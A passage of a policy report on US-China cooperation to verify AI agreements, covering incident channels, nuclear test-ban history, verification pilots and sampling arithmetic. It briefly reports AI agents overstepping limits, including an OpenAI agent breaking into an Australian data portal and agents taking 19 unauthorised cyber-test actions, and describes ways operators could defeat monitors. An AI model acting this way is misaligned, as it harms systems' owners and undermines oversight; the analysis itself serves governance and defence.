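Bessent's words are open to interpretation. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which covers far less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work nine days after the meeting.

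Checking it would be very hard, because a strike an officer approved can look the same from outside as one a machine launched. Human involvement also would not prevent every dangerous mistake. In a case that CNN reported and CCTV News retold, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship, and American forces prepared to board it on suspicion that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence and caught the error just in time. People made the decisions throughout, but they relied on bad information.

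In Shenzhen, the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

Asia Society doubts that either government has the right institution to turn these statements into routine work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results. In China, several ministries, the security services and a new network of AI safety institutions share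 responsibility, and none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. An American official who wanted to discuss a test result might have no Chinese counterpart with both the knowledge and the authority to respond.

### Warnings between rivals at sea

The American and Soviet navies made a modest arrangement of this kind work. Their warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required commanders to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

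The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or send inspectors aboard. It needed neither because both crews usually saw an incident happen, so neither navy had to rely on the other to learn of it. But a company may be the only witness to an AI incident. In June 2026, according to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent broke into the data portal of Australia's health statistics agency. OpenAI did not notice until August and informed Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing could not have carried a warning until OpenAI noticed the break-in.

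*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a fuller structure. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and the two countries would introduce the arrangement in phases. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part. The format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Existing military channels, including a defence telephone link, would handle AI problems involving military forces in the physical world.

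The plan includes consultation and review after an incident, which may be its most valuable part for verification. A review would give the other side a reason to ask for logs, a timeline and the results of any repair, whereas a warning alone would give it nothing to examine. If those requests were met, the two governments would be exchanging evidence for the first time.

### From a warning to a visit

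Rivals can start with an incident channel and add more intrusive measures. The table lists five, from the least intrusive to the most:

| Measure | What it reveals | What the receiving side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | A failure, and roughly how it happened | Little, unless the incident reached its own networks |
| Shared test methods | Which dangers the sender looks for, and how well it can measure them | Whether the method works on its own models |
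| Notice of a large training run | The timing and approximate size of a run | Whether a known site is large enough for it |
| Exchanged declarations | Chips, sites and all large runs over a period | Whether the figures fit its satellite images and chip records |
| Visits | The equipment in a particular building | Whether the building matches its declaration |

A government has little reason to report an embarrassing failure that its rival would never have discovered, so such a report is better evidence of good faith than a warning about an attack already spreading through the rival's networks. A channel reserved for national-security threats might go unused for years, and neither side would know whether the other had suffered no incidents or was hiding them. Regular summaries of smaller incidents would make a lack of reports more informative and give the two teams practice in working together.

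These exchanges would soon require common definitions. If one side reports that a model "escaped control", the other needs to know what test or event led it to say so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. It says the most valuable exchanges could be about tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control.

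Test methods can themselves be sensitive, though, because a good test for weapons knowledge may reveal what its designers know about weapons. According to Asia Society, the US government's cyber benchmark is classified partly for this reason. American accusations of Chinese hacking also make cooperation on cyber risks harder. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin, since neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such capabilities. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency could discuss with China how to organise a test without revealing the questions.

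RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about what to share. It accepts that Chinese researchers will probably rediscover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Comparing frameworks for managing risk is less likely to pass on useful technology, though it also teaches each side less about the other's models.

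Once the United States and China measure models and compute in the same way, they can agree which training runs each should report to the other. If a run takes 90 days, a notice sent two weeks after the start would still leave 76 days for questions. The notice would give competitors useful information about when the sender's next major model might be ready. The receiver could not confirm what the chips were doing. But if a powerful new model later appeared without a matching notice, the other country would have specific grounds for a complaint. This would not expose unreported runs if the developer kept the resulting model secret.

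Exchanged declarations cover a whole period, so their figures have to add up. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus ranged from the equivalent of 36,000 H100s to 141,000. A Chinese declaration of 60,000 would be consistent with this estimate, but China would need to explain a declaration of 20,000. An honest declaration also carries a risk for the sender, because it may reveal sites that the other side's satellites had missed.

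Visitors can also use declarations to decide where to go. Suppose a state declares 50 sites and gives false figures for five of them. If its rival visits seven sites at random, and a visit always exposes a false figure, the chance of finding at least one is about 55%. That is slightly above the 53% that was enough to expose a patient cheat in the earlier example. But visits to declared sites would not find a site the state had left off its list. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also points out that even a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Early visits could check how many chips a building holds but would reveal much less about their use.

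### A joint paper on what could be verified

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve scholars from the United States, China and Britain published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the United States and China might go further. The paper starts from the idea that verification can make states more confident that others are upholding shared safety commitments. That confidence could widen cooperation between the two countries on risks that cross borders.

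The paper draws lessons from past cooperation about what such checks can and cannot do. It then examines how to turn a governance goal into concrete claims that somebody can check, which is harder than it sounds. An inspector would not know where to begin with a goal like "Neither country should secretly build a dangerous model," but evidence can support or contradict a claim like "The 10,000 H100s in this building carried out no undeclared training run in March."

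Those chips could perform at most about 1.1 × 10²⁵ useful operations in March. If reliable records accounted for 95% of their time, the remaining 5% would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²³ operations. A verifier could then rule out a hidden run above 10²⁵ operations on those chips in that month, without knowing how the remaining time was used.

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check such claims. With oversight-based verification, auditors could check the claim about the building by examining its records and questioning its staff. Governments already know how to organise audits, but a foreign government would have to trust the auditors or send its own. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show how little an outside reader may be able to judge.

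A cryptographic proof could protect more secrets. An article in Lawfare explains that cryptography allows one party to run agreed code on private data and show only the result. The other party can be certain that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. A data centre operator might use this method to prove that the centre's records contain no training run above the threshold. But the records could be incomplete, and the proof would not cover chips whose activity was never recorded.

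Infrastructure could help fill that gap if the chips, network equipment or building itself produced the records. One example is the flexible guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie proposed. Inspectors might still have to count the chips to make sure each one had such a device. In this example the approaches depend on one another, because people check that the equipment is complete, the equipment produces the records, and a proof lets the host show what the records contain without releasing them.

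Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they think practical arrangements will require more research and testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry practitioners. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it, already runs on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, it is good enough to verify low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, but verifying very sensitive ones would need serious investment in data-centre security.

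They also consider how to research and develop verification that both countries can trust. Any tool that one side designs alone raises the same fear of hidden weaknesses that complicates guarantee processors. Joint experiments would let Chinese and American engineers try to break a design together before their governments agree on a rule.

This work could take place within the official dialogue. In August, the think tank IFP recommended that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Bessent's public agenda in November covered testing practices and alerts, but he did not mention any work on verification.

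### What would bring China to a deal

Chinese state media have welcomed the dialogue but expect more from it than American officials have offered. 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on an official economic news site, calls for shared experience, joint assessment of risks and work on global rules. It argues that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. The United States maintains such barriers while holding talks on AI risks.

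Some Chinese scholars also want stronger evidence of safety. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University made that case in August in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). It begins with a British government institute's finding that AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Verification may therefore appeal to Beijing as a way to check American companies, as well as to Washington as a way to check Chinese ones.

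A limit on AI development would require much more of China than a dialogue does. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. To get a mutual deal, they argue, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development. The obvious target would be China's supply of advanced chips.

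Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value coming first in AI at 100 and permanent second place at 10, and think they have a 30% chance of coming first in an open race. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37. They would refuse a deal that fixed China in second place, worth 10, as long as they had any chance of winning. They would also refuse a deal worth 35 that kept the two countries level. If throttling cut their chance of winning to 10%, racing would be worth only 19, and they would prefer the level deal.

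Using the same numbers, if Chinese leaders thought the race carried a 10% risk of a catastrophe that left them with nothing, its value to them would fall from 37 to about 33, and they would prefer the level deal without any threat. But if they also saw a 20% chance that the United States would cheat and leave China in second place, the deal would be worth only 30, and they would go back to racing. Better verification and evidence of AI's dangers could therefore partly replace the throttling that Salib relies on to bring about a deal.

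The example leaves out that China could respond to the threat with trade restrictions of its own. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, ABC News reported. Throttling also helps negotiations only if Beijing believes that Washington would stop once China complied, because otherwise China has no reason to make concessions.

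The Carnegie Endowment puts less emphasis on a bargain. Under its idea of "AI safety in parallel", contacts between the two countries should strengthen each side's own safety work. Officials could handle some exchanges, while researchers outside government take on less sensitive subjects. A country benefits from a better test for dangerous models even if its rival gives nothing in return, but both countries could improve their tests without slowing their race to develop AI.

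Many on both sides doubt that a stronger deal is close. Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to work towards coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviet side. American experts often cite Cold War arms control as an encouraging precedent, but some in Beijing may see it as part of a contest that the weaker side lost.

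Asia Society expects that at least a year or two of work will produce a mix of technical contacts, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. The agreements of 2026 fit that forecast better than they fit Salib's bargain. They did not require either government to give up chips, delay models or admit visitors, so they are weak evidence of what China would demand in return for such concessions.

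## Joint technical trials before a treaty

American and Chinese engineers could hold joint technical trials before any agreement on limits. In such a trial, both sides test their instruments on equipment whose true behaviour at least one side already knows, then compare results. They learn how often an instrument misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. They also work out how to install and run the instruments, and each government gains experts who understand the data well enough to defend it at home. The main precedent is the long effort to verify limits on nuclear tests.

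### Three inspections or seven

The United States began alone, with work that did not need Soviet consent. In 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started Project Vela to find out how well anyone could detect nuclear explosions from a distance. Vela paid for satellites that could spot tests in the atmosphere and in space, and for standard seismographs, which record vibrations in the ground, in dozens of countries.

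Underground tests were the hardest to identify because they look much like earthquakes on a distant seismograph. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and usually produces stronger slow waves along the earth's surface. The difference is clear in large events, but background noise hides it in small ones. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

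Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept when every inspection visit was also a chance to spy. No seismologist had calculated either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The argument continued despite more research. Opponents of a full ban warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 Vela scientists tested this with a small nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. A state using this method to cheat would also have to dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the radioactive gases. Daley notes that both sides could cite real science, with opponents stressing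 the most favourable conditions for cheating and supporters stressing the practical difficulties.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified it for 16 years. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), from 1977 they nevertheless observed both this treaty and a companion agreement on peaceful explosions, and they spent much of the 1980s renegotiating how to verify them.

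The trouble lay in converting a tremor into an explosive force, or yield. Seismologists use a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude they record, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the test site. The rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a higher reading than an equal one in Nevada. Suppose that b is 0.75 and the readings from Kazakhstan are 0.3 higher. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would then overstate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of nearly 380.

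American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Adding distant seismographs could not settle whether they were right, because the instruments would all share the same error, so somebody had to take measurements in Kazakhstan.

Private scientists ran joint trials before their governments did. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* records that researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists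 set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test how sensitive the stations were.

Specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that needs an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet side preferred seismographs many miles away, which would keep foreigners further from its weapons.

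In December they agreed to allow both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* quoted a joint statement that committed the two countries in advance to making the methods part of the verification systems for the two treaties if the measurements proved accurate.

On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said scientists from both countries would measure the yields at each site and discuss the results. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* adds that each team brought its own equipment, so neither had to rely on instruments the other had built.

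### What the experiments caused

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, with new rules that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the joint experiments. The experiments removed an obstacle by letting the two governments compare methods using explosions both had measured. Van der Vink and Paine found that the renegotiation changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

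Soviet officials would hardly have admitted American weapons scientists to Semipalatinsk before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, even though the basic physics of seismic waves was the same then. Technical agreement did not determine the timing afterwards either. In November 1987 an American negotiator named Barker told the Los Angeles Times that the treaties could go to the Senate within six months if the Soviet side accepted CORRTEX, but the two governments did not sign the new verification rules until June 1990.

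The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the treaty's elaborate rules for measuring large Soviet explosions were never used. Soviet and American testing ended because the Cold War was ending and because legislators and the public had turned against testing, and measuring instruments had caused neither change.

A slower trial had more influence on the worldwide ban on nuclear tests that followed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries. They designed a network for exchanging seismic data, then tested it in worldwide exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The last exercise became the prototype for monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. When governments began negotiating in 1994, they already had a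 tested design, and they finished the treaty in less than three years.

That treaty is still not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, but every state on a specified list must ratify it first, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Its monitoring network of about 300 stations operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. States can therefore have good evidence about each other's conduct without a binding treaty, but that evidence has not been enough to persuade the holdouts to ratify.

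Some advocates of AI verification overstate the role of technology in this history. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says an X-ray scanner called CargoScan made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The scanner measured missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing other parts of their design. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, and CargoScan only began operating at the factory in 1990. Negotiators had to believe such a device was feasible, but they could reach agreement before one was working.

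The test-ban record suggests that joint trials removed a reason for refusing a deal and saved time once leaders wanted one, but that leaders had to want a deal for their own reasons.

### The first AI pilots

AI verification is still closer to the early days of Vela, the US program to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests, than to 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. Two companies, Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, are building pilots on real AI chips.

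Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is using a rack of Nvidia H200s in a verification system, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Network taps copy the data that passes between machines, and a verifier later repeats a sample of the work to check whether the results match what the operator declared. Software called DiFR compares the results, allowing for the tiny numerical differences that arise even when two chips do the same calculation. Amodo has published results for parts of the system but not yet for the whole.

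One part has to keep a record of all the traffic on a cable. Storing everything would take too much space and expose secrets, so a server reduces each packet of data to a short digital fingerprint. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that an ordinary server could keep up with a link carrying 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) a second when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. AI data centres often use packets of up to 9,000 bytes, so normal traffic should be manageable. But the newest links are four times as fast, and an operator could deliberately send small packets to overload the recorder. An agreement might have to forbid small packets on monitored cables, or treat any gap in the record as a violation.

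A tap would also miss work if the operator stored the results on the machines and moved them out later. Amodo is therefore testing a way to prove that a computer's memory has been emptied. The verifier sends a short random starting value, and the computer must fill its memory with numbers calculated from it. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The processor Amodo tested can perform about 40,900 calculations in that time, but recreating a missing number takes at least 65,536, so a computer that had kept something else in its memory would answer too late.

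Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a memory wipe would take 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, scaling up from tests on other hardware. Including the disks raises this to more than 24 hours, which is too long to repeat often. Amodo corrected an earlier version of these results that had left out part of a security requirement. Most of the remaining work has barely begun. In a status report, Amodo rated as active only four of the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs, according to the open-source project *Fides*.

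Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to test verification against attack at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The servers will do the institute's ordinary work while Lucid's equipment checks claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. A separate team at the institute will try to defeat the checks, for instance by faking power readings, sending data through hidden channels or tampering with the hardware. Lucid builds and repairs the system but cannot review the attack plan in advance. Before any testing, both sides agreed to publish the results, including failures.

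Lucid aims, among other things, to detect when chips are moved and to estimate how much computing they have done from their power use, to within 10%. On a cluster of 32,000 H100s, a 10% error over 90 days amounts to 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for a highly capable model. If each server's error were random and independent, the errors would mostly cancel out. Across 4,000 servers, a typical error of 10% would shrink to 10% ÷ √4,000, or about 0.16% of the total, which is roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. But if the estimates for every server were off in the same direction, as the Nevada formula's estimates were for every Soviet test, adding servers would not help. A cheating operator would look for such a shared error, so a useful trial has to report whether errors are shared as well as how large they are.

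Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would begin monitoring at about sixteen chips, but a frontier cluster may have a hundred thousand. Lucid says that scaling its system to that size is an unsolved problem and that the system is not treaty-grade. The system also cannot detect undeclared chips. The project had published no attack results when Lucid described it.

In describing its pilot, neither company says who pays for it or mentions a Chinese partner. Lucid has said that its attackers have government funding, but it has not named their institute. This arrangement is enough for an independent test of a company's product, but it would do little to reassure Beijing. If a European team tried and failed to break a system, Chinese engineers could not know which attacks the team had overlooked or kept secret.

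### What a first US-China trial could test

The Institute for Progress recommends preparatory work for the US-China dialogue in which the two sides would first discuss which technologies they might use and whether to check each other directly or rely on a third party. Each country would then develop its own tools based on those discussions. This requires less trust than building a system together, but each country could easily end up with tools that the other does not accept.

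Joint trials could sensibly start by testing the claim that a group of chips has only run finished models and has not trained a new one. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposes starting with this claim and adding network taps to existing equipment (*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). The claim would matter in a real agreement because a pause in training would probably let companies keep serving customers.

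The trial could copy the exchange of 1988. Each country would provide a small cluster, and each team would bring its own instruments to the other's cluster. Using models that anyone can download would keep commercial secrets out of the experiment. On randomly chosen days, the hosts would secretly train a model and try to disguise the training, and the visitors would have to identify those days. When the teams needed a random choice that neither could rig, each could pick a number, send the other a fingerprint of it, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers would determine the choice.

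Such a trial would need enough attempted violations to show how often the instrument misses them. If an instrument misses a share r of violations, the chance that it catches all of n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. An instrument that misses 14% of violations would therefore catch 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the visitors would have to catch about 60 in a row, and to rule out one above 1%, about 300.

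False alarms matter just as much. If an agreement covered 50 sites, and the instrument at each had a 1% chance per day of wrongly reporting a violation, there would be about 180 false alarms a year. If the parties could follow up only seven a year, the number of inspections Washington proposed in 1963, the daily rate would have to be about 0.04%. Negotiators in 1963 argued about the number of inspections without agreeing on how many alarms to expect. A joint trial could give American and Chinese negotiators that figure before they discuss inspections, although they would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

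The trial should include Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. An instrument calibrated to estimate an H100's computing from its power use will give wrong answers on a chip with a different design, much as the Nevada formula did in Kazakhstan. China would have to supply some of its own chips and reveal how they behave. The American chips could be easier to arrange, because the United States already allows sales to China of the H200, the chip used in Amodo's pilot.

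Two governments should be able to afford joint trials. The Institute for Progress estimates that one advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for developing prototypes costs tens of millions. It also proposes a competition in which national AI institutes and companies would run small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for proving that someone else had cheated. Chinese and American teams could enter before either government had agreed to an official experiment.

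Publishing everything would be harder than in Lucid's project, because a full account of a successful attack is also a guide to cheating. Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust should keep sensitive methods secret and publish only its conclusions and what remains uncertain. Legislators who distrusted the panel could still dismiss its conclusions, so the two sides would also have to negotiate who sits on it.

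### Whether there is time

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades before governments adopted its ideas. Daley therefore considers it an imperfect model and argues that AI needs short cycles of testing and revision, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

The experiments themselves took much less than two decades. The NRDC's scientists had a station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing their agreement. In September 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed in principle on a joint experiment, and a year later they had finished both explosions. The group spent much of its time building a network that could cover the whole world and waiting for governments that did not yet want a ban. A trial between two countries on a few dozen chips is much more like the two quick cases than the group's work.

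The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty. The physics of an underground explosion was the same in 1996 as in 1976, so the experts' early measurements stayed useful. If the computing used for frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold during Lucid's 18-month project, and companies will be buying chips that the project never tested. Engineers would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation of chips. The procedures for installing instruments, attacking them and agreeing on what counts as a failure should last longer, which is a reason to start with the chips available now.

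A government that doesn't want an agreement could also use trials to delay one. Daley warns of impossible demands disguised as engineering requirements, and a government could always ask to investigate another possible attack on the instruments. The joint statement of December 1987 offers a partial defence, because it committed the American and Soviet governments to use the methods that proved accurate. American and Chinese officials could likewise agree before a trial on the standard the instruments must meet and on a modest step that would follow if they met it, such as using them at one declared data centre in each country.

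## Moving from outside observation to access inside data centres

Installing tested instruments at one declared data centre in each country would be a small start, but it would change what the two rivals let each other see. Satellite images and chip sales could not show what Huawei's campus at Horinger was computing. That evidence is in the code, the data, the traffic between chips and what the staff remember, and a rival can seldom get it reliably unless the operator cooperates.

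*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2025) divides verification into four claims. A verifier has to establish that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rule, that the operator's known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because an operator that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake.

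### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could eventually check all four claims by itself, so a regime using several would have some protection if one failed. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weak point |
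|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips or servers | Needs new hardware and better methods of analysis | The most revealing taps require a redesign of the hardware around the chip |
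| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Could fit existing chips, but the methods are incomplete | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to verifiers in confidence | Usable now | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff on agreed subjects | Usable now | Staff may lie convincingly |
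| National intelligence | Agencies recruit spies, intercept messages and break into computers | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Chips that recorded their own work would give verifiers the clearest view, but would also be the hardest to trust. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the security technology that it and AMD build into their processors. If verifiers found a permanent flaw in 4 million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that chips' reports on their own work need more research and development before regulators could rely on them.

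Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. But they observe the chip from outside, and a power reading does not translate directly into a number of operations because a chip's useful output can range from under 1% to around 90% of its maximum, depending on the task.

States could quickly start using the verification layers that depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. If verifiers regularly met all the staff in private, an employer would find it harder to work out who had reported a violation. These layers become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a project then needs fewer people.

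### Recomputing a random sample of the work

One way to check what chips compute is to repeat some of the work and compare the results. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its operator has declared everything the chips do.

The operator begins by keeping a record of each piece of work, including the model, code, input and output. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each record. The inspector cannot read the record from the fingerprint, but can tell if the operator later presents an altered version, because any change to the record produces a completely different fingerprint.

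Network taps make a separate record of the traffic, as fingerprints or random samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. Simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can check the other's equipment without touching it or having to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the unused parts or the timing.

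The inspector then picks records at random. For each one, the operator loads the full data into a computer in a sealed room on site. The inspector supplies and guards the computer, while the operator controls the room and everything that leaves it. The computer repeats a short stretch of training between two saved versions of the model, or reruns a customer's request, and compares the result with the record. The inspector learns only whether they match.

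If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of doing so.

These percentages mean more as sizes of training run. The 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. If the operator secretly used some of them for an undeclared run, it would have to file false records to account for their time:

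| Size of the hidden run | Share of the site's work | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.32% | about 930 |
| 10²³ operations | 0.032% | about 9,300 |

Checks also have to find the run in time. Daley points out that detecting a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model provides information but not a warning. Ten checks a day would give an even chance of catching a hidden 90-day run within about two days if it used 10²⁵ operations, and within about three weeks if it used 10²⁴. In both cases the run would still be far from finished.

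### What the arithmetic assumes

The most important assumption is that the log covers every chip. The formula gives the chance of finding a false record among those the operator filed, but it doesn't account for chips that have no records. An operator could pass every check at this site while training a model at another. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden clusters from their design and assume that somebody else has made sure the building has no secret radio link or untapped cable.

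The formula also assumes that recomputation detects every false record it tests. If it detected only half of them, 300 checks would find fraud in 1% of records 78% of the time instead of 95%. An operator could make false records pass in several ways. It could run a job once and log it ten times. Every copy would pass, so inspectors would have to search for near-duplicates. It could also submit training code that loads a finished model hidden in the data instead of training one.

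A machine that checks logged work by rerunning it cannot confirm that chips were idle, so an operator might log its chips as switched off while they trained a model. Power readings could expose this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests such readings on Nvidia H200s, using measurements in which training is hidden among declared customer requests.

An operator can also hide information in the small numerical differences between one run and the next if the checking computer tolerates them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits a second. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, assuming that the operator ran the site at full capacity and controlled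 every output. Software that makes each calculation exactly repeatable would largely prevent this leak, and some developers already use it. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete system.

### Why even an honest state may refuse

The operator in this example has agreed to extensive access, which a government might refuse even if it follows the rules. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons partly because a rival inspecting for banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why such limits are rare, they argue, because a state can always let its rival inspect.

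In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the watcher to catch cheating reliably, but not so much that the watcher would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both conditions.

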